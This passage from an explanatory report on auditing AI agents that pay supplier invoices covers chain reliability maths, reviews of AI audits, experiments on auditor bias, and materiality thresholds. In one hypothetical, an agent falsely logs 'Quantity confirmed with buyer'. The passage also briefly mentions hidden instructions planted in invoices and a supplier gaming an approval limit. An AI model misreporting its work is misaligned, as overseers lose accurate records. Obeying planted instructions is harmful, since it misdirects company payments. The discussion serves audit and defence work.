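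The calculation treats every failure as final, so it underestimates the reliability of a system with good checks. If the company runs its old matching program after the agent, the program will stop many wrong payments before any money leaves.

The assumption of independence also fails when parts share a model. If one model reads the invoice, resolves the mismatch and chooses the payment date, an invoice with a confusing layout may cause all three steps to fail. In a chain, such shared failures can reduce the total number of failed payments. Only 1% of payments fail if all ten parts fail on exactly the same payments, compared with 10% if no two parts ever fail on the same payment. The chain's true reliability therefore lies between 90% and 99%, and assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

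The problem arises when one part is meant to catch another's errors. A second check that uses the same model may add little, just as the two agents might both believe the supplier's claim about a phone call. An auditor who multiplies the error rates of two such checks is probably far too optimistic.

### What the product leaves out

The double payment appears nowhere in these calculations. The product has one factor for each part, and on that payment every part counts as a success. To include such failures, the formula needs another factor:

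R = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀ × q

Here R is the reliability of the whole chain, each p is the reliability of one part, and q is the chance that a payment is correct when every part works as specified. Tests of separate parts provide no evidence about q. If one confirmation in 500 is late and each late one leads to a double payment, q is 0.998. The company then makes about 400 double payments a year, worth about $200,000, even if all ten parts always work as specified.

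Testing whole payments, from the invoice to the bank statement, does provide evidence about q. It can also be cheaper. Suppose an auditor tests each of the ten parts 59 times without finding a failure. Each result alone is compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%, so the auditor might multiply ten worst cases and conclude that the chain could be as unreliable as 60%. That is too gloomy, because ten parts that bad would almost never pass 590 tests between them. If failures are independent, the chance that all 590 tests are clean is

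p₁⁵⁹ × p₂⁵⁹ × … × p₁₀⁵⁹ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)⁵⁹

If q is 1, the right-hand side is also the chance that 59 whole payments in a row are correct. So 590 tests of parts support the same 95% limit as 59 tests of whole payments, but only the tests of whole payments account for the possibility that q is below 1.

Tests of whole payments also have drawbacks. A failed payment doesn't show which part was at fault, and a random sample of 59 payments has an 89% chance of including no late confirmations. An auditor who suspects a particular interaction should provoke it, in this case by delaying a confirmation in a test environment and counting the payments.

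### Audits of how the parts work together

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits of this kind. The title understates the problem, since a chain of ten independent links that are each 99% reliable is less reliable than any one of them. The researchers searched six databases in November 2024 for documents that mention AI and auditing close together, and added 77 from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates, reviewers screened titles and abstracts, then full texts. They kept the 58 documents that concerned an audit of an AI system and examined connections beyond the model itself.

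Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents, accepting whatever each one called an audit, and compared the results with practice in aerospace, where auditors have examined how systems fit together since the 1960s. Aerospace audits have an independent outside auditor, follow an established standard or certification scheme, and test for system-level faults on the whole system. The review doesn't count how many documents meet all three conditions, but at most two could, because fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Most also lack an independent outside auditor. Of the 58 documents, 38 introduce or propose an approach rather than apply an existing one.

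The documents often don't make clear who the auditor is. Only 26 use the word "auditor", and most of those don't describe the auditor's position or qualifications. In 38 documents, several people share the work, and readers can't tell who leads it or who is responsible for the result. The system's own developers take part in 27. Including them makes sense because they have the access and the knowledge, but they are then examining their own work. US rules for group audits avoid confusion about who leads by requiring a firm to determine whether it does enough of the audit to be the lead auditor.

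The review found the least about cases where one company's model feeds another company's product, which are the cases the invoice company most needs to understand. Studies of such cases usually assessed the model and the product separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. An audit at the drug company AstraZeneca found that dependence on outside partners for data and models limited what the auditors could examine. Only six of the 58 documents assess compatibility, for example whether connected components run matching software versions.

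The search is two years old and covered mostly academic databases, so it may have missed unpublished work by audit firms and anything written since companies began to use agents more widely. Still, it shows that auditors who wanted to test how an agent's parts interact had few finished methods to copy from the research literature.

### No common unit

Even if an agent has a lead auditor, the results of auditing its parts can't be added up as they can in a group audit. Subsidiaries may use different currencies and accounting rules, but the group's lead auditor can have their accounts converted into dollars under one set of rules. If the Brazilian subsidiary overstates profit by $2 million and the Mexican one by $1 million, the group's profit is overstated by $3 million. The lead auditor can also limit the error allowed in each subsidiary, known as component materiality, so that small errors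 don't add up to a large one.

Tests of an agent's parts may show that the model answered 98% of questions correctly, that the tools were available 99.9% of the time, and that 25 checks of access to the data store found no deviations. These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. A lead auditor can say that another firm covered 30% of a group's assets, but it would mean little to say that examiners had covered 70% of an agent. Multiplying the reliabilities of ten parts has the same problem, because every part must be measured by whether it handled a payment correctly. Uptime and accuracy on general questions don't measure that, so neither can be used as one of the factors.

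Errors in an agent also change size as they pass from one part to the next. A $100,000 error in a subsidiary's cash balance causes an error of the same size in the group's. But if an agent misreads 100 pumps as 1,000, the extra digit turns a $15,000 payment into $150,000 unless a later check stops it. How much an error in one part matters therefore depends on later parts, which the examiner of that part may never have seen.

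The company can express some of the results in dollars. If tests on its own invoices show how often the model misreads an amount, and by how much, the company can estimate the yearly loss. The loss from a stolen password or a hidden instruction is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what the attacker tries. For payments, the auditor doesn't need an estimate and can compare what the bank paid with what the company owed. The bank paid $30,000 for the pumps and the company owed $15,000, so the error is $15,000, whichever part caused it.

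## Experiments on how auditors and investors over-extend earlier assurance

Auditors usually start from last year's file when they assess how risky payments are this year, and they are more likely to compare payments with what the company owed if they think the risk is high. The standards require them to look for changes before they reuse earlier evidence. Researchers have tested how well auditors notice such changes, and whether a good opinion of one thing makes people too trusting of another.

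### Forms filled in with last year's ratings

Early in each audit, auditors rate a long list of risks, such as the complexity of the client's revenue, and record their reasons on a form. Some forms start blank, while others already contain last year's ratings and reasons, which stand unless the auditor changes them. Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018), in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments*, found that auditors with filled-in forms were less accurate about risks that had changed. They were more likely to keep last year's rating, and they worked faster. The effect was smaller among auditors who cared more about accuracy, but it didn't disappear. Of the participating auditors, 22% had used only filled-in forms at work, 28% only blank ones and 50% a mix.

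In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) repeated the experiment with 111 junior auditors from several firms, who averaged 14 months' experience. Each read about a hypothetical client and rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Everyone could open last year's form in a separate file, so the auditors who received the filled-in form had no extra information.

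For the 14 risks that had changed, Bonner and Majors counted a rating as correct if the auditor moved it in the right direction. Auditors with blank forms rated an average of 9.82 correctly, and those with filled-in forms 7.39. The difference is about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary), which researchers conventionally call large.

### An instruction that reduced the harm

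Half the auditors in each group also read guidance that Bonner and Majors presented as coming from the audit firm. It told them to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct" and not to worry about the exact number. It also explained that direction matters because raising a rating when the risk has risen makes the team more likely to find material errors, and lowering it when the risk has fallen saves time. The table shows the average results for the four groups.

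| Form | Instruction | Changed risks rated correctly (of 14) | Unchanged risks rated correctly (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Filled in | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

With the instruction, the gap between the two forms on changed risks fell from 2.43 to 0.85. Bonner and Majors slightly overstate this result when they conclude that the instruction removed the harm entirely. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but with only 27 or 28 auditors per group, the experiment could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. The evidence that the instruction narrowed the gap is marginal (one-tailed p = 0.063, meaning that chance alone would produce at least this much narrowing about 6% of the time). The evidence is stronger that auditors with filled-in forms did better with the instruction than without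 it (p = 0.006).

Bonner and Majors scored direction and told half the auditors to concentrate on it, but that instruction doesn't fully explain the improvement. If it did, auditors with blank forms should have improved too, and they gained only 0.29.

The wording of such guidance seems to matter. In 2018, Bonner and colleagues tried reminding auditors not to rely merely on information from earlier audits and to stay sceptical, both with and without an example from the task. Neither version reduced the harm. The 2025 instruction was more specific, and it made the work easier because an auditor who thought a risk had risen from 3 no longer had to decide whether it was now a 4 or a 5.

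### When filled-in forms do better

For the five unchanged risks, keeping last year's rating was correct, and auditors with filled-in forms got 4.57 right compared with 3.14 for those with blank ones. Which form produces more correct ratings overall therefore depends on how much has changed. Without the instruction, filled-in forms led to correct ratings for 52.8% of changed risks and 91.4% of unchanged ones. The figures for blank forms were 70.1% and 62.8%. If c is the share of risks that have changed, and these rates stay the same whatever the share, the two forms do equally well when

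0.528c + 0.914(1 − c) = 0.701c + 0.628(1 − c)

which gives c ≈ 0.62. Blank forms come out ahead only if more than about 62% of the risks have changed. In the experiment, 74% had. At a stable company the share is probably much lower in most years, so firms have a good reason to fill in the forms.

The total number of correct ratings can hide the mistakes that matter most, though. Suppose the invoice company's auditor rates 20 risks, and the new agent has changed six of them. At the rates above, the auditor would get about 16 ratings right with a filled-in form and about 13 with a blank one. But with the filled-in form, the auditor would get nearly three of the six changed risks wrong, compared with fewer than two with the blank form, and those six include the risk of paying the wrong amount. An audit firm could leave the form blank for the processes the agent has taken over and fill in the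 rest. The auditor would then get about 17 ratings right if the same rates held for a mixed form, which Bonner and Majors did not test.

### A new system and a reassuring test

No published experiment appears to test whether auditors rely too heavily on old tests of controls after a company introduces an AI system. Research on AI in auditing has addressed other questions. For example, *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Prasad and Xiao, 2025) examines how a client's managers react when the auditor's evidence comes from AI.

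The closest match is an older experiment about ordinary software. Brazel and Agoglia (2007), in *An Examination of Auditor Planning Judgments in a Complex Accounting Information System*, gave 74 auditors, with an average of 3.7 years' experience, the file of a client that had replaced its sales system mid-year with an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which connects many of a company's functions. In the previous year's file, control risk was 40%, and the audit plan had 12 procedures and 93 hours. A computer specialist on the audit team had tested the new system's controls and reported that they appeared reliable. Half the auditors learned that this specialist had four years' experience, training in the system and a good record, while the rest learned that the specialist had eight months' experience, no such training and a poor record.

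The auditors did notice the difference, putting control risk at 59% on average with the weak specialist and 48% with the strong one. Auditors who knew more about complex accounting systems also gave higher ratings than those who knew less (60% and 47%). All four averages were above last year's 40%, so no group simply copied the old rating.

The less knowledgeable auditors had more trouble deciding what to do about the risk. With the weak specialist, the more knowledgeable auditors planned more procedures, assigned more of them to senior staff and budgeted more hours, while the others stayed closer to last year's plan. Independent experts also judged the more knowledgeable group's plans more effective, by a wider margin when the specialist was weak. Part of the reason is that the more knowledgeable auditors could name more of the new system's risks, an average of 4.8 with the weak specialist,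 compared with 2.2 for the others. General audit experience made no significant difference.

Brazel and Agoglia measured knowledge by asking the auditors to compare themselves with their colleagues, so confidence may explain some of the result. The participants also couldn't consult a manager, who might have improved a weak plan. Still, the same thing could easily happen in the audit of an agent. An auditor who has heard that AI makes mistakes may raise the risk rating for payments but still check the same kind of random sample as last year. By the earlier calculation, a sample of 59 would almost certainly contain none of the 20 invoices with hidden instructions.

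Auditors also stay close to old plans when they look for fraud. Fay, Jenkins and Popova (2015), in *Effects of awareness of prior-year testing strategies and engagement risk*, told some of 64 auditors how the team had tested for fraud the year before. Those auditors started from the old strategy and adjusted it too little. Hiding the strategy helped only partly. Auditors who hadn't seen it were more likely to want a forensic specialist's advice on high-risk audits, but they concentrated on generally known danger areas and their firm's standard procedures, which would be little help against a danger as new as prompt injection.

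### Good impressions that spread

Auditors can also give one piece of evidence too much credit because they think well of something else, which psychologists call a halo effect. *The halo effect in business risk audits* (O'Donnell and Schultz, 2005) reports two experiments that tested for this effect in experienced auditors. Many audit firms begin by assessing the client's business strategy. Auditors who had made such an assessment were less likely to adjust their risk ratings when an account changed in a way that didn't fit the client's operations. Auditors whose assessment was favourable were also less likely to adjust them. O'Donnell and Schultz conclude that the assessment made auditors more tolerant of figures that didn't fit.

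Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright, in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*, tested whether a client's good record has a similar effect. Sixty-three senior auditors, 90% of them from the four largest firms, examined a client's investment in a company that made needleless injectors. The investment had no market price, and the client had estimated its value by discounting future cash flows, which means reducing each future amount to what it is worth today. A lower discount rate gives a higher value. At a rate of 11%, $1 million due in ten years is worth about $352,000 today, compared with about $258,000 at 14.5%.

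The client wanted to use 11% and supported this with the rates of three other companies. The company most like the investment used 14.5%, a poorer match used 10.5%, and the poorest match used 9%. Half the auditors read that the client's earlier estimates for other investments had proved accurate, and the other half read that the client had needed to reduce those estimates substantially.

Auditors who read about a bad record planned to examine the client's figures more closely than those who read about a good one, rating the scrutiny needed at 6.57 compared with 5.33 on a nine-point scale. That is sensible, and auditing standards call for comparing past estimates with what happened. But the auditors who read about a good record also rated the poorest match as more reasonable (3.45 compared with 2.30, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations). A company of the wrong size in the wrong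 industry is no better a match because the client has a good record, even if that record is some evidence that the client is honest or careful. The auditors in the good-record group also chose a lower discount rate, 12.4% on average compared with 14.0%, which raised the client's average gain on the investment from $3.7 million to $6.7 million.

Every group of auditors saw a history, so the comparison alone can't show whether the good record lowered the rate or the bad one raised it. But a panel of ten audit partners saw the same case without the history, and all of them chose 14% or more, with an average of 14.7%. The auditors who read about a good record were furthest from these experts.

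The partners then read about the client's record, and all ten said it would not change their view of the three companies. Nine said the same about the discount rate, and the tenth raised it from 15% to 16% after reading about a bad record. This doesn't show that partners are immune, because they had already committed to an answer. Ten senior auditors who followed the same steps responded similarly, yet the record swayed the seniors in the main experiment, who read it first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the influence is unconscious and disappears once people consider it directly. The difference could also be due to when the auditors read the record. Either way, auditors' own reports are weak evidence that a good record doesn't influence them.

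The average ratings barely support Bhattacharjee and colleagues' further argument that a good record made auditors worse at telling weak evidence from very weak evidence. Replacing a weak match with a very weak one lowered the rating by 0.82 among auditors who read about a good record and by 1.00 among the others.

In a second experiment, with 62 auditors, the record concerned a less closely related estimate, of how much of the client's stock had become obsolete. The record still clearly affected the discount rate (12.4% after a good record and 13.5% after a bad one), but its effect on the rating of the poorest match could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

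Auditors can also let a bad impression of one control affect how they judge another. In *Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (2010), 90 audit partners judged a compensating control, which makes up for a weakness elsewhere. Some learned that the client had an unrelated material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a material error could reasonably go uncaught. Those partners wanted a more precise control and more testing of it. But information about the client's overall inherent risk made no difference, so a general impression doesn't always affect how auditors judge a control.

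Auditors' opinions of their own tools can also bias their judgment. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors examined an overstated valuation with an analytics tool. Some heard that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical. Those who also believed their tool was more sophisticated than other tools gave too much weight to evidence for the conclusion the partner seemed to prefer. When the partner wanted more scepticism, auditors' beliefs about the tool had no effect.

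### Investors and unaudited information

Investors see only the published result of an audit and can be mistaken about what it covered. Companies often link their audited accounts to web pages that no auditor has examined. Hodge (2001) found that investors who read such linked pages mistook more unaudited information for audited than those who read the same material on paper. They also thought the unaudited information more credible, and those who found it more credible expected the company to earn more. Kelton (2006), in *Internet Financial Reporting*, gives Hodge's error rates as 37% for linked pages and 22% for paper, so confusion was common even without links. Labelling each item "audited" or "not audited" weakened the effects.

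One of Hodge's groups read on a screen with links and the other read on paper, so the groups differed in two ways. Kelton added a group that read on a screen without links, and used graduate business students instead of investors. The students judged a company's financial condition most accurately on paper, though links seemed to help those reading on a screen with some judgments. Reading on a screen may therefore have contributed to Hodge's result, but Kelton measured how well the students understood the company's finances, not whether they knew what the auditors had examined.

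Seals of approval might add to the confusion. Pike and Lanis (2003), in *Hyperlinking Audited Financial Statements to Unaudited Information*, hypothesized that WebTrust, a logo for websites that accountants had examined, could strengthen the effect Hodge found. They did not test this, but an ISO 42001 badge beside a vendor's description of its agent could pose a similar danger.

Links may influence professional investors less than retail investors. Durney found in *Connecting the Dots* that linking a company's risk disclosures to the relevant lines in its accounts changed retail investors' judgments. A separate test with 92 professionals found no significant difference, according to the American Accounting Association. Neither test dealt with the distinction between audited and unaudited information, so they don't show whether professionals would make the mistake Hodge described.

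### Which causes have support

Bonner and Majors consider three reasons why auditors keep ratings that someone has already filled in. The first is implied endorsement, where people take the existing answer as advice from whoever put it there. They cite an experiment in which participants could read either of two summaries, but only one was on the desk, though most could easily have asked for the other. More participants chose the summary on the desk than when both were there, and they were more likely to say the experimenter wanted them to read it.

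Some evidence from auditors supports this. Bonner and Majors estimate that filled-in forms reduced correct ratings by about 3.4 among auditors who felt strongly that keeping last year's answer was acceptable when unsure, and by about 1.1 among those who didn't. But the evidence that the instruction helped the first group more is marginal (p = 0.088), and both reminders that failed in 2018 targeted this cause.

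Effort is a somewhat better supported explanation. Reconsidering a rating takes more work than leaving it alone, and Bonner and colleagues found in 2018 that auditors worked faster with filled-in forms. In the 2025 experiment, auditors who cared less about accuracy gave about 3.4 fewer correct ratings when the forms were filled in, while those who cared more gave only about 0.6 fewer. The instruction also helped the auditors who cared less about accuracy more (p = 0.049).

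The third possible cause is fear of regret. People tend to blame themselves less for a mistake made by doing nothing than for one made by acting, so keeping the old rating feels safer. Bonner and Majors found no support for this, but their questions also covered missed errors and budget overruns, so the answers may reflect those worries instead. The instruction's success doesn't show which cause matters most, because Bonner and Majors designed it to address all three.

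A general good impression is a separate cause, since it can affect auditors who start with a blank form. Experiments by O'Donnell and Schultz and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues support this. The 90 partners were indifferent to overall inherent risk, which suggests that the effect depends on the kind of information and the judgment the auditor has to make.

### Applying the results to an agent

All of these experiments concern financial auditors or investors, and many of the auditors were fairly junior. Applying the findings to audits of agents takes some guesswork, but the invoice company's auditor faces similar temptations. The form may already contain "Invoice matching: low risk, control effective", along with a persuasive reason from the year before, and the process still has the same name. Brazel and Agoglia's participants received a document that described the new system and its possible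 problems. An auditor whose client has quietly added an agent may get no such document, and will then have less reason to reconsider the rating.

The audit firm could adapt the instruction that worked in 2025 and ask auditors whether the risk of a wrong payment has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the agent took over. A general appeal for scepticism would probably do less, given the failures in 2018. The firm would also need to assign the work to someone who knows how agents fail. Otherwise, the auditor may raise the risk rating without changing the tests.

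Halo effects are harder to prevent because the good impression may be deserved. Suppose the agent has handled thousands of simple invoices correctly, and its vendor has a clean SOC 2 report on security. The auditor then finds "Quantity confirmed with buyer" beside the invoice for 120 pumps. Neither the agent's record nor the SOC 2 report is evidence that anyone spoke to the buyer. It would make sense for the auditor to compare the invoice with the delivery record before reading about the agent's successes, just as the partners judged the three companies before they saw the client's history. This order would add almost no work, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test it as a remedy.

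Labels like Hodge's could help people who read the audit file later. Beside each control, the auditor could write what was tested and when, for example "tested March 2025, old matching program". A manager reviewing the file would then see that nobody had tested the agent.

Auditors can also overreact. After finding a serious fault in the agent, an auditor may start to doubt the warehouse count too, although nothing about it has changed. In Bonner and Majors' experiment, auditors with blank forms and no instruction got 37% of the unchanged risks wrong. An auditor who retests the warehouse has fewer hours left for the payments.

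## Materiality: how large an error or weakness must be to matter

Auditors look for material errors, meaning those that could change a reader's decision, alone or together with other errors. Materiality helps auditors decide which controls to test, how many payments to check and which errors they can leave uncorrected. But accountants developed the concept for readers of financial statements, and some of the harm an agent can do never appears in those statements.

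### The 5% starting point

Auditors need a dollar amount to plan their tests, and many start with a percentage of a figure that readers care about. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation. The invoice company has a pre-tax profit of $20 million, so 5% gives a materiality of $1 million.

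If the agent gets 0.5% of the year's 200,000 payments wrong, and the whole $500 of an average payment is an error, the 1,000 wrong payments total $500,000, or half of materiality. The total reaches materiality, $1 million, at an error rate of 1%, or 2,000 payments. At 1.5%, 3,000 wrong payments total $1.5 million, so even an agent that is right 98.5% of the time could make the accounts materially wrong through its mistakes alone.

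Many errors affect only part of a payment. The company pays $18,000 instead of $15,000 on the invoice for 120 pumps, so a sixth of the payment is wrong. If all the agent's errors were like that, an error rate of 1.5% would cost $250,000 a year. A company can also lose money without misstating its accounts. If it records 120 pumps in stock when it has 100, its accounts overstate the stock by $3,000. If an accountant notices and records the loss, the accounts are right, but the company has still lost $3,000.

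### Small errors that can be material

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) discusses a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that this is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff reject that reasoning. They accept 5% as a first step, but say the company and its auditor must then consider the circumstances. Under a test from the US Supreme Court, an error is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen the correct fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule.

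The staff list circumstances that can make a small error material. It may hide a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turn a loss into a profit, keep the company within the terms of a loan, or raise the managers' bonuses. Suppose analysts expect the invoice company to earn $20 million, and it really earns $19.9 million. If the agent fails to record $200,000 of invoices, the company reports $20.1 million. The error is only about 1% of profit, but it hides from investors that the company missed the forecast.

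A small illegal payment can also be material under the PCAOB's *AS 2810* if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. If the agent pays $18,000 to a supplier under sanctions, the auditor has to consider the possible fine as well as the $18,000.

Errors can be material even if they cancel out in the profit figure. An agent that books suppliers' refunds as sales overstates revenue and expenses equally and leaves profit unchanged. The SEC staff say a material overstatement of revenue still makes the accounts misleading. They also warn about small errors that recur. If an agent adds $500,000 of non-existent goods to the stock records each year and nobody removes them, the balance sheet overstates stock by $1 million after two years.

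US-listed companies are also legally required to keep reasonably accurate books, whether or not an error is material. SEC staff generally tolerate insignificant errors that arise from a system's normal operation, but they are less tolerant of errors that a company knows about and could correct cheaply. If management learns that the agent regularly books freight charges to the wrong account, and one more sentence in the prompt would stop it, the small amount is a weak reason for not adding that sentence.

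### Performance materiality

If materiality is $1 million, an auditor who looked only for errors above that amount could miss errors of $500,000 in supplier payments, $300,000 in stock and $300,000 in payroll, which together come to $1.1 million. The FRC calls the probability that smaller undetected errors add up to more than materiality "aggregation risk". To reduce it, auditors plan their tests around a lower amount, called performance materiality. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) has a similar amount, called tolerable misstatement. It also requires a lower materiality for accounts where smaller errors would influence investors, such as dealings with a director's own business.

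If the auditor sets performance materiality at $700,000, the highest acceptable error rate for payments falls from 1% to 0.7%. By the earlier formula, the number of clean tests needed rises from 299 to 427, so the 59 clean tests that rule out a 5% error rate are far too few.

Auditors use judgement to decide how far below materiality to set the amount that guides their testing. The FRC has them consider the errors they found in earlier audits and the errors they therefore expect this year. A company with few past errors can therefore justify a higher amount and less testing. But if the old matching program handled the payments in those years, an auditor who keeps last year's percentage is relying on the old program's results, even if every test of the agent is new.

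### Thresholds for parts of a group

Under the IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised)*, the auditor of a group with several subsidiaries sets a threshold for each one, called component performance materiality, which must be below the group's own performance materiality. It should ordinarily be lower the more widely the group's transactions are spread across subsidiaries. The thresholds can add up to more than the group's, because the subsidiaries are unlikely to all have large undetected errors at once. Stewart and Kinney (2013) point out in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality* that the standards do not explain how to choose the amounts and that practice varies.

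The Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008) offers a method, using a group with five equal subsidiaries and a materiality of $5 million. Suppose the auditor allows each subsidiary the full $5 million and accepts a 5% risk of missing an error that large in each. The chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%, which is far too high. Giving each subsidiary $1 million would be safe but wasteful, because all five would have to contain an undetected error of that size before the total reached $5 million.

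The method looks for a figure in between. Let X be the number of subsidiaries with an undetected error as large as their own threshold. If each has a 5% chance of one, independently of the others, then

P(X > 1) ≈ 2.3%

P(X > 2) ≈ 0.12%

The group auditor in the example accepts a risk of 2%, so the plan has to allow for two such subsidiaries at once. Dividing the five subsidiaries by two gives a multiple of 2.5, so the thresholds can add up to 2.5 × $5 million = $12.5 million, or $2.5 million for each subsidiary.

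According to the Journal of Accountancy's fuller account, the model does not explicitly consider errors that are systematic rather than independent. This is a serious limitation if all five subsidiaries use the same agent. In the extreme case, an update to the agent causes a $2.5 million error in every subsidiary or in none. The chance that more than two subsidiaries have errors is then 5% instead of 0.12%, and the total error when this happens is $12.5 million.

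The IAASB describes a better approach, in which the group auditor tests the subsidiaries' transactions as a single population, often using the group's own performance materiality. The auditor can do this if the transactions are alike, carry the same risks and go through controls that work consistently. Payments by a shared agent could qualify if every subsidiary uses the same prompt and permissions. A subsidiary that has told the agent to accept part deliveries without asking would need separate tests.

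### Many errors in one day

On a working day, the company pays about 800 invoices worth $400,000 in total. The calculation with an error rate of 0.5% spreads the agent's mistakes evenly over the year, at about four a day, but a model update can cause hundreds at once. The table compares steady errors with three other patterns. In the second and third, the agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong on ordinary days and every payment wrong while a faulty update is in use.

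| Pattern | Wrong payments in the year | Error rate for the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady errors | 1,000 | 0.5% | $500,000 |
| Faulty update for one day | about 1,000 | 0.5% | about $500,000 |
| Faulty update for three days | about 2,600 | 1.3% | about $1.3 million |
| One deceptive invoice format, used 102 times for $9,900 | 102 | 0.05% | about $1.01 million |

The first two rows have the same annual figures but very different risks. Another three days of steady errors cost about $6,000, while two more days of the faulty update cost $800,000 and take the total past materiality. Whether the error becomes material depends on how quickly someone notices it, which the annual rate does not measure.

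In the last row, the supplier keeps each invoice at $9,900, below the $10,000 at which a manager has to approve it. The error rate is 0.05%, well below the 1% that seemed to be the dividing line, yet the total exceeds $1 million.

A company can work out how quickly it needs to detect a fault. If it pays V dollars a day and a share s of that money goes out wrongly for t working days, the error is

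E = V × s × t

With V = $400,000, a fault that affects every payment reaches $1 million in two and a half days. One that affects 4% of the money takes about 62 days, or roughly a quarter. Quarterly monitoring, like the legal team's in Emett's example, could therefore miss a material error even at the 4% rate.

### Judging a weakness by what it could let through

Auditors who give an opinion on a company's controls must also judge the severity of weaknesses that have not yet caused an error. The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Severity depends on how likely the controls are to fail and how large the resulting error could be, whether or not an error has occurred.

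Suppose the invoice company finds out in November that its agent has had permission to edit delivery records all year. Staff check every edit and find that the agent never used the permission. No payment was wrong, but the agent could have changed the records used to check payments, and $100 million passed through the process. The auditor has to judge whether an error of more than $1 million was reasonably possible. This doesn't require calculating a probability or assuming that all $100 million was at risk, since small errors are often more likely than large ones. But an error of more than $1 million is hard to rule out when the agent reads suppliers' messages and resolves mismatches.

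Another control may reduce the severity, but only if it is precise enough to stop or catch a material error. The bank's $600,000 daily limit is not enough by itself, because two days at the limit come to $1.2 million. It might be enough if an employee also checked each day's payments against the warehouse's count, which the agent can't edit, before the next day's went out. Weaknesses can also add up. A missing record of prompt changes and an approval screen that hides edited orders may each be tolerable but together amount to a material weakness in the control of payments.

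The PCAOB has auditors consider a year without detected errors when they decide how much to test, though such a year doesn't prove that a control works. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works, so a few bad payments can outweigh a long clean record.

If a material weakness remains at the year-end, the auditor has to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, even if every figure in the accounts is correct. The company can avoid an adverse opinion by removing the agent's permission in November, provided the new arrangement runs long enough for the auditor to test it. But to rely on the delivery records for the whole year when auditing the accounts, the auditor still needs evidence that they were reliable before November.

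### Immaterial to the accounts, serious for other people

Suppose the agent sends a file with the bank details of 1,000 suppliers to the wrong recipient. Notifying the suppliers and answering their questions costs $50 each, or $50,000 in total, which is a twentieth of materiality. The auditor of the accounts may have little more to do if no large fine or lawsuit seems likely. The error is much more serious for the suppliers, because a criminal with their bank details can write convincing requests for money. Some suppliers may be individuals whose business account is also their household account.

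An auditor could correctly judge the leak immaterial, since the accounts are for investors and lenders. The FRC has auditors consider the needs of readers of the accounts as a group, not the effect on particular people. The SEC staff's bulletin is likewise not definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts, such as auditor independence (Federal Register, 1999).

A financial auditor's decision that an agent is not material can be mistaken for a judgement that it is safe. The PCAOB does not require auditors to test controls whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement. An auditor may therefore leave out an agent that only answers suppliers' emails, because it doesn't pay anyone or record anything in the accounts. If the audit file lists the agent as "not material", a security manager might think that someone has examined it and found little risk, when nobody has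 tested whether it gives away bank details. An opinion that the company's controls over financial reporting are effective is no evidence about this agent.

Even in the systems they test, auditors don't have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, and the PCAOB tells them not to issue a report stating that they found none. A company that wants assurance about its suppliers' privacy practices needs an examination with criteria for privacy.

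### Materiality without dollars

Examinations of security or privacy have no profit figure from which to calculate a threshold, so the examiner first has to decide whose needs count. IAASB's *EER Assurance* (2018), a staff paper, uses the example of a report on a hospital. The government wants to know whether the hospital needs more resources, the public wants to know whether it is available and safe, and a cancer patient wants to know whether it can treat their illness. The report might be meant for the government and the public but not for the individual patient. A report on the invoice agent would also need different thresholds for investors, who care about profit, and suppliers, who care about their bank details.

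In a SOC 2 examination, the service auditor considers quantitative and qualitative factors, according to Unified Compliance's summary of the AICPA's guide. For example, an auditor might test 25 accounts of former employees and find one that stayed open for a week after its owner left, a deviation rate of 4%. The auditor may reasonably treat this as minor if the account could only read help pages. But if it could change the prompts of every customer's agent, the same deviation rate may mean that the supplier failed to meet the security criterion.

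The audit firm Linford & Co points out that materiality also applies to the supplier's description of its system. A description that omits the laboratory whose model reads the invoices could seriously mislead customers, even though it contains no financial error.

The AICPA has recognised that materiality is hard to judge when an examiner can't measure the subject in numbers. It asked for comments on a discussion paper in 2019 (Journal of Accountancy, *Determining materiality for nonquantitative subjects*, 2019) and issued guidance a year later. The guidance is not authoritative, so examiners don't have to follow it (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Discussion Paper Prepares CPAs Making Professional Judgments on Attestation Materiality*, 2020).

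If a subject has several measures in different units, the examiner can set a threshold for each. *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, describes this for environmental and social reports, where emissions and workplace injuries can't share a threshold. For an agent, a company might accept errors in up to 0.5% of the money paid, require staff to detect a faulty update within one working day, and treat any disclosure of bank details as material. Separate thresholds prevent a good result on one measure from hiding a bad result on another.

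### Thresholds in proposals for AI audits

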